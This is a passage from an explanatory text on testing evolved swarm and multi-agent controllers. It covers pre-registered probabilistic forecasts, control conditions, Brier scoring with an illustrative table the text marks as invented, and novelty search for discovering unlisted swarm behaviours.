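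A designer can still map how behaviour varies with conditions by evolving a new population at each point, as Giardini and colleagues did at 3,024 points. This takes a lot of computation, so most designers will have to rely on a few small trials. Whether these predict the full-sized run depends on the system. Trials with ten gathering robots were a good guide to runs with 1,000. But small simulated worlds were a poor guide to whether agents in larger ones would forage inland, and language-model strategies that cooperated in groups of four stopped cooperating in groups of 64. Running the trials at two or three sizes at least shows whether the result changes with size over that range.

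### Writing a forecast that can fail

A designer can forecast how often a behaviour will appear, even if only a simulation can reveal what one particular run will do. Vega and Nowzari argue that predicting emergence is a contradiction in terms, because the only way to know what will happen is to "press play and find out". The charts do come from pressing play, but this happens thousands of times in a simulator before anyone uses real robots.

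Ronald and Sipper recommend extremely rigorous testing for products that contain evolved controllers, because engineers have no theory to predict where such a controller will stop working. A written forecast makes the testing stricter, because it fixes what counts as failure before anyone sees the result.

Scored forecasts of multi-agent runs, recorded in advance with probabilities, are hard to find, even in studies from 2025 and 2026. Kaiser and colleagues wrote down that rewarding prediction might speed up a swarm's decisions, but gave no probability. The prediction that a circle would need nine robots was specific enough to be proved wrong, but it also had no probability. Kumar and colleagues checked their Core War formula on programs not used to fit it, which is a fair test of the formula but does not test what anyone expected beforehand.

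A good thing to predict before a run is whether Reynolds's boids would still evolve to fly in parallel if their built-in alignment rule were set to zero.

The designer first needs a way to measure "flying in parallel". Vega and Nowzari define a group behaviour as a set of measured quantities that fall within stated limits. The designer could treat each boid's heading as an arrow of length 1 and average all 200 arrows. The average arrow has a length of 1 if all the boids face the same way, and close to 0 if they face in random directions. A run might count as aligned if the average arrow for its best flock has a length of at least 0.9 over the last 100 time steps of a fresh test.

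The designer has to choose the number of runs together with the result that would refute the forecast. Suppose the designer expects at least 90% of runs to end aligned, plans 20 runs, and will reject the forecast if 15 or fewer do. This rule will wrongly reject the forecast about 4% of the time if the true rate is 90%, and correctly reject it about 95% of the time if the true rate is only 60%. With five runs and a cutoff of three or fewer, the designer would fail to reject the forecast about a third of the time at a true rate of 60%.

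### Choosing what to compare with

Each control condition should remove one possible cause. Reynolds thinks keeping the right spacing causes the alignment, so one control should evolve flocks without the spacing score. Another should test random settings with no selection, for the same reason Pilgrim and colleagues included neutral runs in their market experiment. The alignment rule stays at zero in both controls.

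A control can change what a result means. André and Nolfi found that simulated robots very rarely helped unrelated partners. To measure how often robots helped by accident, they tested the same robots with invisible partners. The robots helped visible partners less often than invisible ones, so they were actively avoiding helping. Without the control, the low rate of helping could have been mistaken for indifference.

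The designer should forecast the controls as well, and save all the forecasts before starting the runs. Trial runs can inform the forecast, but they shouldn't count towards the result.

A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each claim and its outcome, counted as 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if false. The results in this table are invented.

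| Claim | Probability | Aligned runs | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the spacing score, at least 16 of 20 runs align | 0.7 | 17 | 1 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Without the spacing score, at most 10 of 20 align | 0.6 | 14 | 0 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| With random settings, at most 4 of 20 align | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

The Brier score is (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.15. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. A designer who had been 95% sure of all three claims would have been right about two of them but scored 0.30, worse than answering 50% each time.

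We learn about the flock from the claim that failed, since the score only measures the forecaster's accuracy. If 14 of 20 populations aligned without any reward for spacing, spacing can't be the whole explanation, and the next experiment might remove the reward for avoiding collisions.

Judging someone's forecasting fairly requires claims about many different experiments. Three claims are too few, and repeating a run does not add independent forecasts. Suppose Bernard and colleagues had given each of their 40 populations a 90% chance of communicating by signal strength. None did, so the score would have been 0.9² = 0.81, but all 40 errors would have come from one mistaken belief about how the agents would use the channel.

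### Behaviours that nobody listed

A more basic weakness of forecasts is that they cover only the behaviours somebody thought of. Sims could not have given a probability to creatures falling over without first imagining that they might. Adding "something else" to the list, with its own probability, helps a little. A designer who gives it 2% is claiming to know nearly everything the agents might do, and can check that claim against the record after a few experiments.

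A computer can also help extend the list. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, searched for everything a swarm of eight robots with one-bit sensors could do. The controller was again four numbers, this time a forward speed and a turning speed for each sensor reading. They used artificial evolution that rewarded controllers only for producing group behaviour unlike any found so far, a method called *novelty search*.

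The program needs some way to tell how different two behaviours are. In earlier work, people had chosen the measurements by hand, which brings back the problem of having to know what to look for. Mattson and colleagues instead trained a neural network on videos of simulated swarms with randomly chosen controllers. The program cropped and rotated each video in two different ways. It trained the network to turn both versions into similar lists of numbers, and different videos into dissimilar ones. Each behaviour then becomes a point, and its novelty is its average distance from the *k* nearest points already in the collection:

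novelty = (1/k) × Σ (distance to the i-th nearest point)

With *k* = 3, a behaviour at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from its nearest neighbours scores 0.2, and one at distances of 2, 3 and 4 scores 3. The program copies the controller that produced the second behaviour. Once the collection contains several behaviours like it, similar ones score poorly, so the search moves on to different ones. At the end, the program sorts the collection into groups of similar behaviours for a person to look through.

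The search found gathering, circling and dispersal without anyone specifying them. This is encouraging, but designers already knew about all three, so it is weaker evidence that the method would find a behaviour nobody had imagined. The results also depend on the simulator. Mattson and colleagues matched theirs to measurements of real robots, and report that behaviours found in an unmatched simulator were much less likely to work on the robots.

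A collection like this shows which behaviours are possible, but how often each one appears doesn't indicate how often selection for another goal would produce it, because novelty search seeks out rare behaviours. A designer could, however, score everything in the collection with the planned fitness function and watch the behaviours that score highest. If Sims had done this with a varied collection of block creatures, some tall ones that toppled over would probably have been near the top. Sims could then have changed the fitness function, or at least estimated how likely falling over was to evolve.
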